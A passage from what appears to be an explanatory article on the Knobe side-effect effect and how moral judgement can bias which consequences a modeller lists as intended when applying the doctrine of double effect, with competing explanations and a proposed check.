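In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment that raises a problem for anyone listing intended consequences. In one version of the story, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he does not care about the environment and only wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment, and people tend to say that he harmed it intentionally. In the other version, the programme *helps* the environment and the chairman gives the same reply, but people tend to say that he did not help it intentionally.

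In both versions the chairman foresees the side effect but neither wants nor needs it. People's answers seem to differ because the effect is good in one version and bad in the other. According to The Psychologist, Knobe himself thinks the moral character of an action's consequences influences how people judge seemingly non-moral facts, such as whether someone acted intentionally.

Suppose, for illustration, that the profit has a utility of +3 and the environmental harm −1. If the profit is the only aim listed, the programme meets all five of HERA's conditions, with a total utility of 2. If the modeller instead follows the ordinary opinion that the chairman "harmed the environment intentionally" and lists the harm as an aim too, the programme has a bad aim and becomes unacceptable. This threatens double effect because the list cannot independently support the verdict when the harm is on it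 only because people disapprove of it. Conversely, a modeller who thinks an action is justified may for that reason classify its harm as merely foreseen, and double effect will then appear to confirm that belief.

Moral views can also affect judgements about causation and knowledge. Cushman and Young cite an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, in which people held a speeding driver more responsible for causing a crash if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than if he was rushing home to hide an anniversary present. Many studies have also found that people more readily say an agent knew about a side effect if it violates a norm. A modeller's moral views could therefore influence which consequences they list as intended, caused or foreseen.

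### Explanations of the asymmetry

How serious the threat is depends on why people answer as they do. The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues hold that people understand every moral situation as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim and fill in whichever part is missing, so they infer intent when they see suffering. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes this as a causal model with an extra arrow from the victim's suffering back to the agent's perceived intention. If the theory is right, ordinary attributions of intention are partly moral judgements, and a modeller should not copy them into a list. But the algebra does not explain the asymmetry, because Varshney assumes that inferred intention depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. Varshney does not set out to test the theory.

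A second explanation is that people compare the agent's attitude with the one they would expect. Most people expect a chairman to oppose environmental damage and welcome environmental benefits, so if he is indifferent to both, he seems to lean towards the damage and away from the benefits. In *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy compared several explanations in six studies, and this one accounted best for the answers. When they experimentally changed the attitude people would expect, judgements of intentionality changed as predicted. They also found the effect with some norms that merely describe what people usually do.

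This second explanation has better evidence and makes the problem slightly less worrying. People may be judging the chairman's attitude from a different starting point, rather than condemning him first and then adjusting the facts. But the starting point still reflects what they think a person should or normally would care about, so a modeller could bring a norm into the list without noticing.

The effect also doesn't seem to explain away the difference between means and side effects. If people saw any death as intended, this would hide the distinction in some trolley experiments, but people should then reject both versions of the loop, as Feltz and May argue. In the failed replications, large majorities accepted both. People also clearly distinguished means from side effects when judging intention in Cushman and Young's stories with trivial stakes, where there was no moral judgement to produce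 the difference.

A modeller's best protection is to avoid the everyday question of whether someone did something "intentionally". Bratman had already argued that people can do something intentionally without intending it. His tests give the same result in both versions of the chairman's story, because the chairman would not adjust his plans to make sure the environment was harmed or helped. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' definition also gives the same result in both, provided the utilities represent what the chairman wants rather than what the modeller thinks is good.

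A modeller can also run Knobe's experiment on a finished list of intended consequences. The modeller replaces a harmful side effect with a beneficial one and keeps what the agent wants and believes about the rest of the plan the same. If the harm was on the list but the benefit would not be, the entry probably reflects the modeller's disapproval, and the condition against bad aims should not rely on it.
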